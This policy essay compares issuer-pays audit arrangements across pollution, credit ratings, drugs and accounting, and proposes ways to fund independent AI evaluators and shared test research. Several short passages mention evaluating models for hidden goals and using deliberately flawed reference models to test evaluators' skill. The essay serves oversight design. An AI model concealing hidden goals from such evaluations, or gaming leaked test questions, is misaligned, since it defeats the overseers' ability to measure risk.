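A developer that controls publication can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that each evaluation misses half the time. If the developer commissions three independent evaluations, it has an 87.5% chance of getting at least one clean report, and it can publish that report and withhold any that found the flaw.

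Under an issuer-pays arrangement, the party being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator. The name comes from bond issuers, who pay agencies to rate their bonds. AI companies have the same arrangement with the auditors they are hiring under September's White House accord.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they hire and pay. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. It could also strike off firms for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

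In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change this system for a random half of 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned each plant in this half an auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

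These repeat visits, or back-checks, showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. For particulates from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, when 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. False particulate readings tended to fall just below the limit. Auditors reported 73% of plants at 75–100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range.

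The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. So the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. That figure depends partly on extreme readings from a few plants in the comparison group, and it shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, which explains why those plants reacted most. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Truthful reports would probably have reduced pollution much less if nobody had been willing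 to act on them.

The trial does not show which part of the reform mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as one package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. The reform also did not end false reporting. Auditors in the reformed group still reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

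The trial is also an incomplete model for AI because the researchers raised the money for the central pool, so it did not test a pool funded by the audited companies. A compulsory fee that stays the same whatever the auditor reports should give any one company little leverage, but this is an inference from the trial, which did not test such a fee.

### Back-checks when nobody knows the right answer

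An auditor in Gujarat had to worry about a second person with the same instruments. Let $g$ be what an evaluator gains from a lenient report, $c$ the chance of a back-check, $d$ the chance that a back-check exposes a false report, and $L$ what the evaluator loses if exposed. Honesty pays when

$$c\,d\,L > g$$

Suppose an AI evaluator would lose $10 million in future work if it were caught filing a false report, and an overseer back-checks one report in five. If back-checks catch nine in ten of the false reports they examine, the expected penalty for filing one is $1.8 million. If they catch only one in ten, the expected penalty is $200,000, and a fairly small follow-on contract would outweigh it.

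Back-checks work well for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a model can complete a particular hacking exercise, but much less well for open questions, such as whether it has hidden goals. For open questions, it matters more to reduce $g$ by having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

Overseers could make answers to some open questions easier to check by planting the answer themselves. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract by Rahman (2012) in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. In AI, an overseer could give an evaluator a model with a deliberately trained flaw and present it as an ordinary assignment. Kalkar and colleagues recommend similar blind tests of evaluators' skill, borrowed from forensic science. Such tests would show whether an evaluator can find planted flaws, though natural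 ones may be harder to find.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate securities backed by mortgages. A bank that could not get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could try another. US Senate investigators later found that agencies had downgraded to junk more than 90% of the AAA ratings on subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 2007.

Those downgrades do not prove that the conflict of interest caused the bad ratings, because the agencies' models also assumed that house prices would not fall nationwide, and an honest agency could have made the same mistake. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite give better evidence. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged securities more accurately than the team closer to the business, and that the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later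 downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies, and found that the ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

Investors once paid for credit ratings. The big agencies switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, and one common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Public reports on AI models would have the same problem, so readers seem unlikely to pay for them.

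In 2010, after the crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would choose which rating agency gave a complex security its first rating. The final law required a study instead, and regulators never adopted the idea. By 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of private auditors.

Defenders of issuer-pays argue, with some justification, that an evaluator known for leniency is worth little to anyone. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that some auditors in Gujarat did good work even when plants chose and paid them. But these auditors seem to have stayed in business by using their reputations to protect selected clients from the regulator. Plants with better auditors incurred fewer costly penalties, although the estimates of what those auditors earned are imprecise. In AI, a favourable report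 from a respected evaluator might similarly discourage a regulator from investigating further.

### Honest work on the wrong question

Drug trials show that a sponsor can influence the evidence without anyone falsifying data. In a Cochrane review of medical evidence, Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often and favourable conclusions 34% more often. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

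Heres and colleagues (2006) examined 33 sponsored trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, and about 90% favoured the sponsor's drug. One drug could beat another in its own maker's trials and lose to it in the other company's. Sponsored trials may look better in general because companies have a motive to run large trials only on products they expect to work, but that doesn't explain these conflicting results. A sponsor can favour its own drug by giving the rival drug at an unsuitable dose or by measuring an outcome on which its own drug does well. An AI developer that sets the scope of an evaluation has comparable choices, such as how many attempts the testers get and which tools the model can use.

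Selective publication can also distort the evidence. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared FDA records of 74 antidepressant trials with the journal articles about them. The FDA judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive, but 94% of the published trials appeared positive, because companies had left many of the others unpublished and presented some as successes. Companies paid for all the trials, but the FDA had a more accurate picture than journal readers because it required all the results.

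The case of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French breast implant manufacturer, shows how an evaluator can miss fraud when its review is too narrow. European law let manufacturers of high-risk devices choose and pay the private body that certified their products. The company chose the German inspection firm TÜV Rheinland, then filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received the company's implants. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it mainly reviewed the manufacturer's quality system. It did not test the implants or examine purchasing records that might have revealed the wrong silicone. The company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence from inspectors.

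The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on signs of a problem. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent. European rules now require surprise audits at least once every five years. TÜV Rheinland might well have missed the fraud even if an independent fund had hired it for the same limited job.

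### Accountants and the people who check them

In accounting, companies still choose and pay their auditors, but they also pay a separate body to oversee those auditors. Congress created this body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions from the company in consulting fees. The new law restricted the consulting that auditors could do for companies they audit. It did not require companies to change audit firms regularly, though three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had recommended this in testimony.

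Public companies and stockbrokers must pay the PCAOB an annual "accounting support fee". Each public company's share depends on its market value. The SEC approves the PCAOB's budget, which was about $400 million for 2025. The money pays for inspections of auditors, not for the audits. A company that dislikes an inspector's findings cannot withhold its fee.

In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed. Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The figure still suggests that, two decades after the reform, inspection alone has not prevented a good deal of weak auditing.

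British financial regulation goes further by letting the Financial Conduct Authority order an independent review of a firm and appoint the reviewer itself. The regulator can also let the firm appoint the reviewer, and the firm pays either way. Several reformers want something close to this for AI, but applied to every company rather than to individual cases.

### Four proposals for AI

Kalkar and colleagues propose a legal requirement for developers to pay into a pooled fund. The evaluators would be independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or their systems. A fund administrator that none of the contributing companies controls would collect the fees and select, assign and pay the IVOs. A separate oversight body would decide which organizations qualify as IVOs.

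The administrator would divide the money into five accounts:

- core verification, for the evaluations themselves
- a protected reserve for repeating evaluations and responding to incidents, which neither funders nor the original evaluator could block
- shared methods and new entrants
- public reporting
- administration and oversight

IVOs would bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation. A committee would first decide which bids were technically good enough and only then compare costs. A developer could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay as the IVO reached agreed milestones, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

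This differs from Gujarat in two ways. First, a committee weighs bids instead of assigning evaluators by lottery. The committee can match evaluators to difficult work, but developers can lobby it, which a lottery prevents. Second, there is no accuracy bonus, though good quality reviews would help an IVO win later assignments, which is a weaker version of the same incentive.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay a fee. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer government oversight of private auditors to direct government testing, partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

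Because the clearinghouse is opt-in, a developer that expects a bad result can stay out. Customers might treat a developer's absence as a warning, which would push it to join, but it could always say it was protecting trade secrets. The clearinghouse would need to offer something developers value, such as easier access to government contracts.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), the oldest of the proposals, would have companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund that chooses and pays the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected channel for reporting interference. Gujarat's old system also used rotation and still failed. Koivula and Tlaie model their plan on the original TÜV, which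 German entrepreneurs founded after a fatal boiler explosion in 1865. The implant case shows that a long tradition of inspection is not enough, although it does not refute the comparison.

Mandatory insurance would give the evaluator, in this case the insurer, a financial stake in being right. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI, argues that developers should have to carry liability insurance instead of choosing and paying a certifier. A developer could still shop for a lenient insurer, but an insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the claims.

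| Proposal | Who pays | Who picks the evaluator | Who oversees | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory fund with an administrator | Developers, through fees set by law | A committee under the fund administrator | A body that designates IVOs, and a public body that approves the fund's budget | Whether anyone can build the institutions, most of which do not exist |
| Federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | The federal government | Whether developers with risky models would join |
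| Assessment fund with a 0.05% levy | Developers, perhaps with donors | The fund | An independent nonprofit | Whether companies would keep paying a fund that criticised them |
| Mandatory insurance | Developers, through premiums | Probably the insurer, which the developer chooses | Probably insurance regulators | Whether insurers can price rare disasters |

### What the levy would raise

Koivula and Tlaie used capital spending of $19–100 billion per company in 2025. 0.05% of that is about $10–50 million each, which they compare to the average audit fee of a large American company.

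Spending has since grown a great deal. For 2026, Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). The levy would be about $110 million for Amazon, $103 million for Alphabet, $85 million for Microsoft and $73 million for Meta, or $370 million altogether.

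That is too high, because the proposal covers only capital spending on general-purpose AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, for example, and all these companies own equipment that does ordinary computing. If half of the spending counted, the four would owe $185 million. That would still be more than ten times the $17 million grant METR received in 2024.

Whether $185 million is enough depends on how often developers release models. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers average about two months between releases. Six developers at that pace would release 36 models a year. If each evaluation cost $5 million, the total would be $180 million, leaving only $5 million for repeat tests or new methods. The fund could save money by reserving full evaluations for larger changes.

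The levy might also collect little from OpenAI and Anthropic, because they rent much of their computing power and rent is mostly not capital spending. Amazon and Microsoft, which did not sign the September accord, paid the largest and third-largest shares. A levy on all spending on AI computing, owned or rented, would reach the developers more directly. It would have to avoid charging twice for the same data centre, once when Microsoft builds it and again when OpenAI rents it.

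Linking the levy to capital spending makes the fund grow in a boom, as its designers intended, but also shrink in a slump. If companies halved their capital spending, the fund would lose half its income even if they released just as many models. A reserve or a minimum annual payment would help.

### Skill and access

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because dozens of certified firms could take the same standard measurements, but few organisations can test a frontier model for hidden goals. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. If only four evaluators were competent to do a job and two had conflicts of interest, a lottery could choose between only two. It would be sensible for a committee to list the qualified evaluators for each kind of test, then choose among them at random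 when there are enough.

An assigned evaluator may also get less help from the developer than one the developer picked. The developer's staff can answer questions slowly or provide the wrong version of a model, and an outside evaluator may not notice. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding, so that a developer could not pass by withholding information. Evaluators would also need a legal right to access, since otherwise developers might accept the finding and release the model anyway.

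### When all the payers want the same thing

A pooled fund takes away any one company's power to punish its evaluator, but the companies still share interests. All of them might prefer a low levy, narrow tests and confidential reports. If they hold seats on the fund's board, or can withdraw their money together, they can push for these without discussing a particular evaluation.

Voluntary funds are the most exposed to pressure from developers. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring together the founding members and supply the first money. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund, but it would still have to ask the industry for more. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has the same problem despite its legal separation from the company. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust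 to run the board for six years, and board members cannot lose their contracts without the trustees' consent, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust. A statutory fee avoids this problem as long as the legislature does not let the payers negotiate it down.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people. This could happen if a certificate gave a developer a defence in court. Companies would then share an interest in certificates that were easy to obtain, even if a pool assigned evaluators fairly.

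Moving control to government replaces some of these conflicts with political ones. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre (CAISSI) had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be independent. A president who wanted American models released quickly, or who disliked a particular company, could use the same channel to influence results. Fixed terms for the people who run a fund, published rules for assigning evaluators and outside audits would make interference by companies or the White House harder to hide.

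### Can an insurer price a disaster that has never happened?

Insurers have a good record with risks that produce many claims. A company that insures most of a neighbourhood against fire benefits when any building there becomes safer, so it may pay for precautions that no single homeowner would. An article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) uses this example to argue that insurers can sometimes provide essentially public goods. Its author works for an AI insurance company, but the argument is sound when losses are common enough to measure.

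AI disasters do not provide that feedback. Suppose one developer has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance. The fair annual premiums are $100 million and $10 million. Over ten years, the riskier developer has a 90% chance of causing no disaster, and the safer one has a 99% chance. An insurer that relied on claims to distinguish them would learn very little in that time, and both developers would have replaced their models many times. A competitor could win both customers by charging too little and still profit every year until a disaster happened.

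Besides lacking validated tests, insurers often cannot see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. It notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and still did not develop a way to verify customers' security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that some insurers are trying to avoid AI risks, including AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, which have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

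An insurer, like a developer, can lose no more than its assets, so it has too little reason to look for dangers bigger than it could pay for. Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover AI disasters directly through a compulsory programme, charging each developer a fee based on its risk. The government can pay far more than an insurer and could use the fees to reward caution. It would still need somebody to measure the risk, and Trout concedes that even governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe.

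## How can competitors share the cost of answers they all need?

Regulators, hired evaluators and insurers all need tests that measure the risk of an AI model, but no developer wants to pay alone for research that its rivals can use. Other industries have dealt with this by jointly funding a research body or by making latecomers compensate whoever first paid for a study. AI developers have so far contributed modest sums to a voluntary fund. Companies seem most willing to share costs when the law would otherwise require each of them to do the work alone.

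### What developers could share

Validation studies and human baselines are well suited to sharing because another developer can use them at no extra cost. Six developers splitting a $1 million set of baselines equally would each pay about $167,000, instead of $1 million for their own set.

Reference models, in which researchers have planted a known flaw to test evaluators' skill, are most useful when everyone uses the same ones. If one team catches eight flaws in ten and another catches four, the first team may be better, or its models may have been easier to search. Using a common set would remove that doubt, at least until evaluators learned which flaws to expect.

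A secure testing facility, where outsiders can examine a model but not copy it, has limited room. A developer with ten models could fill it while a developer with one model waited. Members could split the fixed cost and each pay for the days they use.

### Vehicle makers and their regulator

In 1977 the Clean Air Act began to require US vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency got on badly. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) describes the result as "dueling, defensive science". In 1980 the two sides set up the Health Effects Institute, which Greenbaum later led, to produce research that both would trust.

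The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors agree on the board of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), but the board appoints two scientific committees without consulting them. The Research Committee invites proposals, picks studies and follows their progress. When a study ends, the Review Committee, which had no part in choosing it, evaluates the report and writes a commentary. HEI publishes both, whatever the findings. Sponsors can comment on HEI's five-year plan but cannot select, oversee or evaluate studies, according to *HEI's Research and Review Processes*.

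People who chose a study have a reason to defend it, so the second committee is a useful check. It is also cheap. In the year to June 2025, the institute spent about $403,000 on reviewing studies, equal to about 5% of the $8.5 million it spent on its main research programmes, according to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025).

The institute's best-known project began after the EPA set new limits on fine particles in 1997. The agency had relied partly on the Six Cities Study, in which Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. Death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one. Critics in industry and Congress questioned the methods. Some people wanted the data made public, but others replied that the participants had joined on a promise of confidentiality.

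Harvard and the American Cancer Society, whose larger study had found a similar pattern, both asked the Health Effects Institute to organise a reanalysis. They agreed to open their data to a team the institute would choose. *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how the institute's board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and picked a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. A separate panel from the institute's Review Committee judged the team's work.

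Krewski's team audited a sample of the original records and reran the calculations. For the Six Cities Study, they put the risk of death in the most polluted city at 1.28 times the risk in the least polluted, compared with 1.26 in the original. They then tested whether the result held when they added other factors, such as physical activity and changes in population. Most made little difference. Allowing for the general fall in particle levels over the years substantially weakened the Six Cities result, but it stayed statistically significant. In the Cancer Society data, adding sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, also weakened the link between particles and death.

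The reanalysis resolved the suspicion that the original numbers were wrong, but it could not prove that particles caused the deaths. The reviewers said no single study of this kind could.

AI developers and their critics also argue about evidence that outsiders cannot see. A jointly funded body could choose a team to rerun an alignment assessment on a developer's confidential transcripts, then publish the conclusions without the transcripts. This would test whether a different team gets the same answer using the same method. The team would have to work faster than Krewski's project, which ran from 1998 to 2000.

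Credibility with both sides also does not guarantee useful research. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, found that EPA and industry officials considered the institute's work objective, and that the EPA got $2 of research for each federal dollar. But the EPA rated only "at least 44 percent" of the research as highly relevant to current policy, so up to 56 percent may have been less relevant.

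Joint funding also doesn't stay balanced by itself. The EPA's grant for the air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA spent more on separate contracts for energy research, so its total payments rose slightly, but the air pollution work probably now depends more on industry.

### Drug companies that pool their evidence

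A biomarker is a biological measurement, such as bone density or the level of a protein in the blood, that doctors use to assess a disease or a treatment. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health launched the Biomarkers Consortium nearly 20 years ago with the NIH, the FDA and the drug industry's trade body, according to NIH Record's *Celebrating Two Decades of Biomarker Innovation*. Companies contribute money, data and staff to projects that check whether a biomarker is reliable enough to use in trials.

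The FDA takes part from the start. In 2019 the consortium had members from nearly 60 private organisations, and FDA officials made up almost a third of its executive committee (Diagnostics World News, 2019). Companies can therefore find out what evidence the FDA might accept before they pay for it, which device makers that went first often could not do.

The consortium's clearest success involves bone density. Trials of osteoporosis drugs traditionally had to follow thousands of patients for several years, until enough of them had broken bones. Researchers wanted to know whether drugs that raised bone density also prevented fractures, but no single company had run enough trials to answer that, so they combined patient data from many past trials run by different companies. In late 2025 the FDA accepted bone density as a stand-in for fractures. It was the first surrogate endpoint to qualify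 through the agency's programme for such tools. The decision came almost a year later than expected, according to Pink Sheet's *PDUFA VIII Could Boost US FDA Biomarker Qualification Program Resources, Incentives*.

Companies working alone have less reason to look for generally useful answers. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* counted 77 requests to European regulators to qualify a biomarker between 2008 and 2020. Companies started 36 of them, and it classed 20 of those as concerning a single drug programme.

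The FDA's programme is slow even when the research is good. *Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025) found that the programme had accepted 61 biomarker projects by July 2025. Half were still at the first stage, and only eight biomarkers had qualified. The programme has no funding mechanism of its own, so companies can pool money for a study and then wait for an agency that lacks the staff to judge it. A fund for AI test methods should probably also pay for the people who decide whether to accept them.

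### Paying for a rival's study

A pool suits companies that know in advance that they need an answer. Pesticide law also provides for companies that need it later. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a company that registers a new active ingredient gives the EPA its safety studies. For ten years, nobody else can rely on those studies without permission. After that, a later applicant can rely on a study by offering to pay, until 15 years after the study was submitted. If the two companies cannot agree on a price within 90 days, either can demand binding arbitration. The EPA does not delay the new product during the dispute.

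The law gives no formula for sharing the cost, so the companies have plenty to argue about. Suppose the first company spent $20 million on studies of a weedkiller, and a newcomer expects to win 10% of sales. The newcomer offers $2 million, in proportion to its expected market share. The first company asks for $10 million, half the cost, because two companies now use the studies. It might also ask for extra to reward it for the risk it took and to reflect the years the newcomer saved.

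Companies also challenged the system in court. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto argued that letting rivals rely on its data was a taking of its property. The Supreme Court found no taking for data submitted after the 1978 rules took effect, because companies knew the terms when they submitted it. A year later, in *Thomas v. Union Carbide*, the Court upheld the system's compulsory arbitration. An AI regulator using this approach should therefore announce it before anyone pays for a study.

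The EU's chemicals law, REACH, requires companies that make or import the same substance to register it jointly. It forbids them to repeat tests on vertebrate animals, so a newcomer has to ask for the existing results. Both sides must make "every effort" to share the cost in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way. If talks fail, the European Chemicals Agency looks at how each side negotiated and can let the newcomer use the data, while national courts can decide how much the newcomer owes. After small firms complained that they could not tell what they were paying for, a 2016 regulation required itemised costs. It also made equal shares the default when companies cannot agree on another rule.

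Companies that share the cost of a study can still end up with poor evidence. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* notes that US and EU chemicals laws have tried to move testing costs to manufacturers, but gaps remain and much of the data is "of very poor quality". A company that has to buy a study only to satisfy a rule may prefer the cheapest one the regulator will accept.

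For AI, cost sharing would be useful for validation studies rather than tests of individual models, since one model's results are weak evidence about a rival's model. Suppose five developers split a $20 million study and a sixth joins a year later. If the newcomer pays an equal share of $3.33 million, each founder gets back about $670,000 and all six have paid the same. But the newcomer already knows that the study worked, so charging only an equal share would give every developer a reason to wait. If one such study in five fails, the founders spend an average of $25 million for each success, and a fair share for the newcomer is about $4.2 million.

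FIFRA has also led to joint research that is closer to AI method research. The EPA can require companies already selling pesticides to provide new data, and the companies may produce it together. In 1990, 38 of them formed the Spray Drift Task Force to measure how far pesticides blow off the field. Drift depends mostly on wind, equipment and droplet size, so one set of field trials could serve nearly every product. The results went into a computer model that regulators could use too.

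### What AI developers have tried

The AI Safety Fund is the main attempt by competing developers to pool research money. The Frontier Model Forum announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. It makes grants to outside researchers, including for work on testing models for biological and cyber risks. That initial funding would pay for about half of the $20 million study. By comparison, the Health Effects Institute took in $13.3 million in one year.

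In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed a more ambitious body that would bring developers and outside evaluators together, set priorities, delegate evaluations and produce standards. They listed six outside evaluators, three of which were working on deception, and worried that effort was misallocated and that groups were not sharing knowledge. Their plan ended with a workshop, a final proposal and a search for funding, so nobody had yet agreed to pay.

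Shared software has spread more easily. In 2024, AISI released Inspect, its framework for building and running evaluations, as open-source code. An evaluator can write a test once and run it on many developers' models, which saves engineering time but does not ensure that the test is valid. That December, MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, released AILuminate, a shared safety benchmark for chatbots. MLCommons publishes some of the prompts for practice and keeps others hidden for official scoring.

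Most of the newer plans are still only proposals. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of their proposed compulsory fund on open, time-limited grants for reusable methods, training and tests of evaluators' skill. Everyone would get the results on equal terms, and the people judging grants would have no say in who wins evaluation contracts. Two of the four authors also organise FRAME, a recent effort at Virginia State University to study how AI systems behave in real use.

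### Dividing a $20 million bill

Return to the five developers that would each save $6 million from a $20 million study, and would all gain from equal shares. Charging by revenue sounds fairer, but it can stop the study from happening. Suppose the five have 50%, 25%, 15%, 7% and 3% of their combined revenue:

| Share of revenue | Equal shares | By revenue | By revenue, with a $5 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|
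| 50% | Pays $4m, gains $2m | Pays $10m, loses $4m | Pays $5m, gains $1m |
| 25% | Pays $4m, gains $2m | Pays $5m, gains $1m | Pays $5m, gains $1m |
| 15% | Pays $4m, gains $2m | Pays $3m, gains $3m | Pays $5m, gains $1m |
| 7% | Pays $4m, gains $2m | Pays $1.4m, gains $4.6m | Pays $3.5m, gains $2.5m |
| 3% | Pays $4m, gains $2m | Pays $0.6m, gains $5.4m | Pays $1.5m, gains $4.5m |

The largest developer would refuse to pay $10 million for a $6 million benefit. If it left and the others kept splitting the cost by revenue, the second-largest would owe $10 million and leave too, and the study would not be worth its cost to the remaining three. A $5 million cap on each developer's share prevents this by passing any excess to the other developers, again in proportion to revenue.

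A law can also keep the largest developer in the pool by requiring any developer that stays out to produce its own validation study. If that study cost $20 million, the largest developer would save $10 million by joining, even under the revenue rule. Vehicle makers faced roughly this choice when they helped set up the Health Effects Institute, as did the pesticide companies in the Spray Drift Task Force, but the AI Safety Fund's donors did not.

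Dividing the cost by revenue works better when benefits rise with revenue. If the same $30 million of savings were split in proportion to revenue, the largest developer would save $15 million and pay $10 million, and all five would gain. Equal shares would not work in that case, because the smallest developer would pay $4 million to save $900,000. The benefit of a study that makes tests cheaper depends mostly on how many models a developer tests, so the number of major releases might be a better basis than revenue for dividing its cost.

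The developers could declare how much they expect to save and pay in proportion, but each would have a reason to understate its savings. A developer that declared $2 million instead of $6 million would pay about $1.5 million instead of $4 million. If all five did this, their declared savings would total $10 million and the study would appear to cost more than it saved.

Computing power is harder to lie about, especially when a developer rents it from another company. It also roughly tracks capability, so the developers with the most advanced models would tend to pay most. But a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one and get much of its ability with a fraction of the computing power. A fee that started at a fixed threshold would also give developers a reason to stay just below it.

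Charging developers by the type of model they build would be safer than charging them by risk. Every developer whose model can give detailed help with laboratory biology, for example, could contribute to research on tests for weapons risk, whatever its own results. Charging by risk appeals to people who think polluters should pay, but somebody would have to measure the risk first, which is the purpose of the research. A higher fee for a worrying test result would also give developers another reason not to test for risks.

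Most of these rules could let small firms pay less or nothing. Exempting the smallest developer would cost the other four only $600,000 under the revenue rule, but $4 million under equal shares. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a sliding scale like that of the International Accord, through which clothing brands pay for factory safety programmes. That scheme is voluntary, however. A small AI developer can still build a dangerous model, so developers exempt from the fee should still have to take the test.

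### Why rivals hold back

AI developers that pooled their safety research could be suspected of using it as a cover for doing less, particularly if they also discussed release dates. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint research programme to slow the introduction of pollution controls. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing.

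US law leaves room for honest cooperation between competitors. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition. Companies that notify the government of the venture pay only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit, instead of the usual triple damages. A pool that studied test methods, published its results and avoided discussing prices and launch plans would be fairly easy to defend. Including the regulator, as the Biomarkers Consortium does, would help.

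Secrecy is a harder problem because the most useful evidence is often the most embarrassing. A study of why alignment assessments miss problems would need examples of misses, which a developer will not want to share with competitors. One possible solution is the arrangement used in the Six Cities reanalysis, where the researchers who saw the confidential data did not work for the companies that helped pay for the study. Reference models could also be built from models whose weights are already public, but evaluators would then have to check that the results held for stronger models.

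Shared tests are also easy to spoil. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a test question's power to separate models is proportional to $1 - z$, where $z$ measures how far the question has leaked or become predictable to developers, so a question with $z = 0.5$ has lost half its power. Sharing a test makes leaks more likely because more people handle the questions. If each of five developers had an independent 5% chance of leaking a test in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 23%. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing the procedures but protecting the questions and replacing them regularly. Developers could pay for such a pool of questions without seeing them.

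Some developers will stay outside any voluntary pool and use whatever it publishes, which is annoying for the members but often good for everyone else. If the members kept a better weapons test behind a $4 million fee, a small developer might skip the test, and the public would bear the risk. Pesticide law handles this better by letting the newcomer use the data first and leaving the companies to argue about the price afterwards. An AI regulator could do the same for developers that need its permission to sell, but it would struggle to collect payment from a foreign company that posts its model's weights online for free.

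## When should the public pay?

Developers may pool money for research that cuts their costs, but they have little reason to fund a study that could embarrass all of them. Taxpayers are the obvious source of money for such studies, and for tests that depend on state secrets. Public spending is harder to justify for research that rich companies would have paid for anyway. Public budgets are also unreliable, as the US government's AI testing centre shows.

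### What public money can buy

A charge for using a validated test can shut out people outside the industry. Suppose the five developers from the earlier example paid for their $20 million study and charged outsiders $1 million to use the test. A university team that wanted to check the developers' claims would probably not use it. If the public had paid for the study and the results were open, the university, a start-up and a foreign regulator could all use them.

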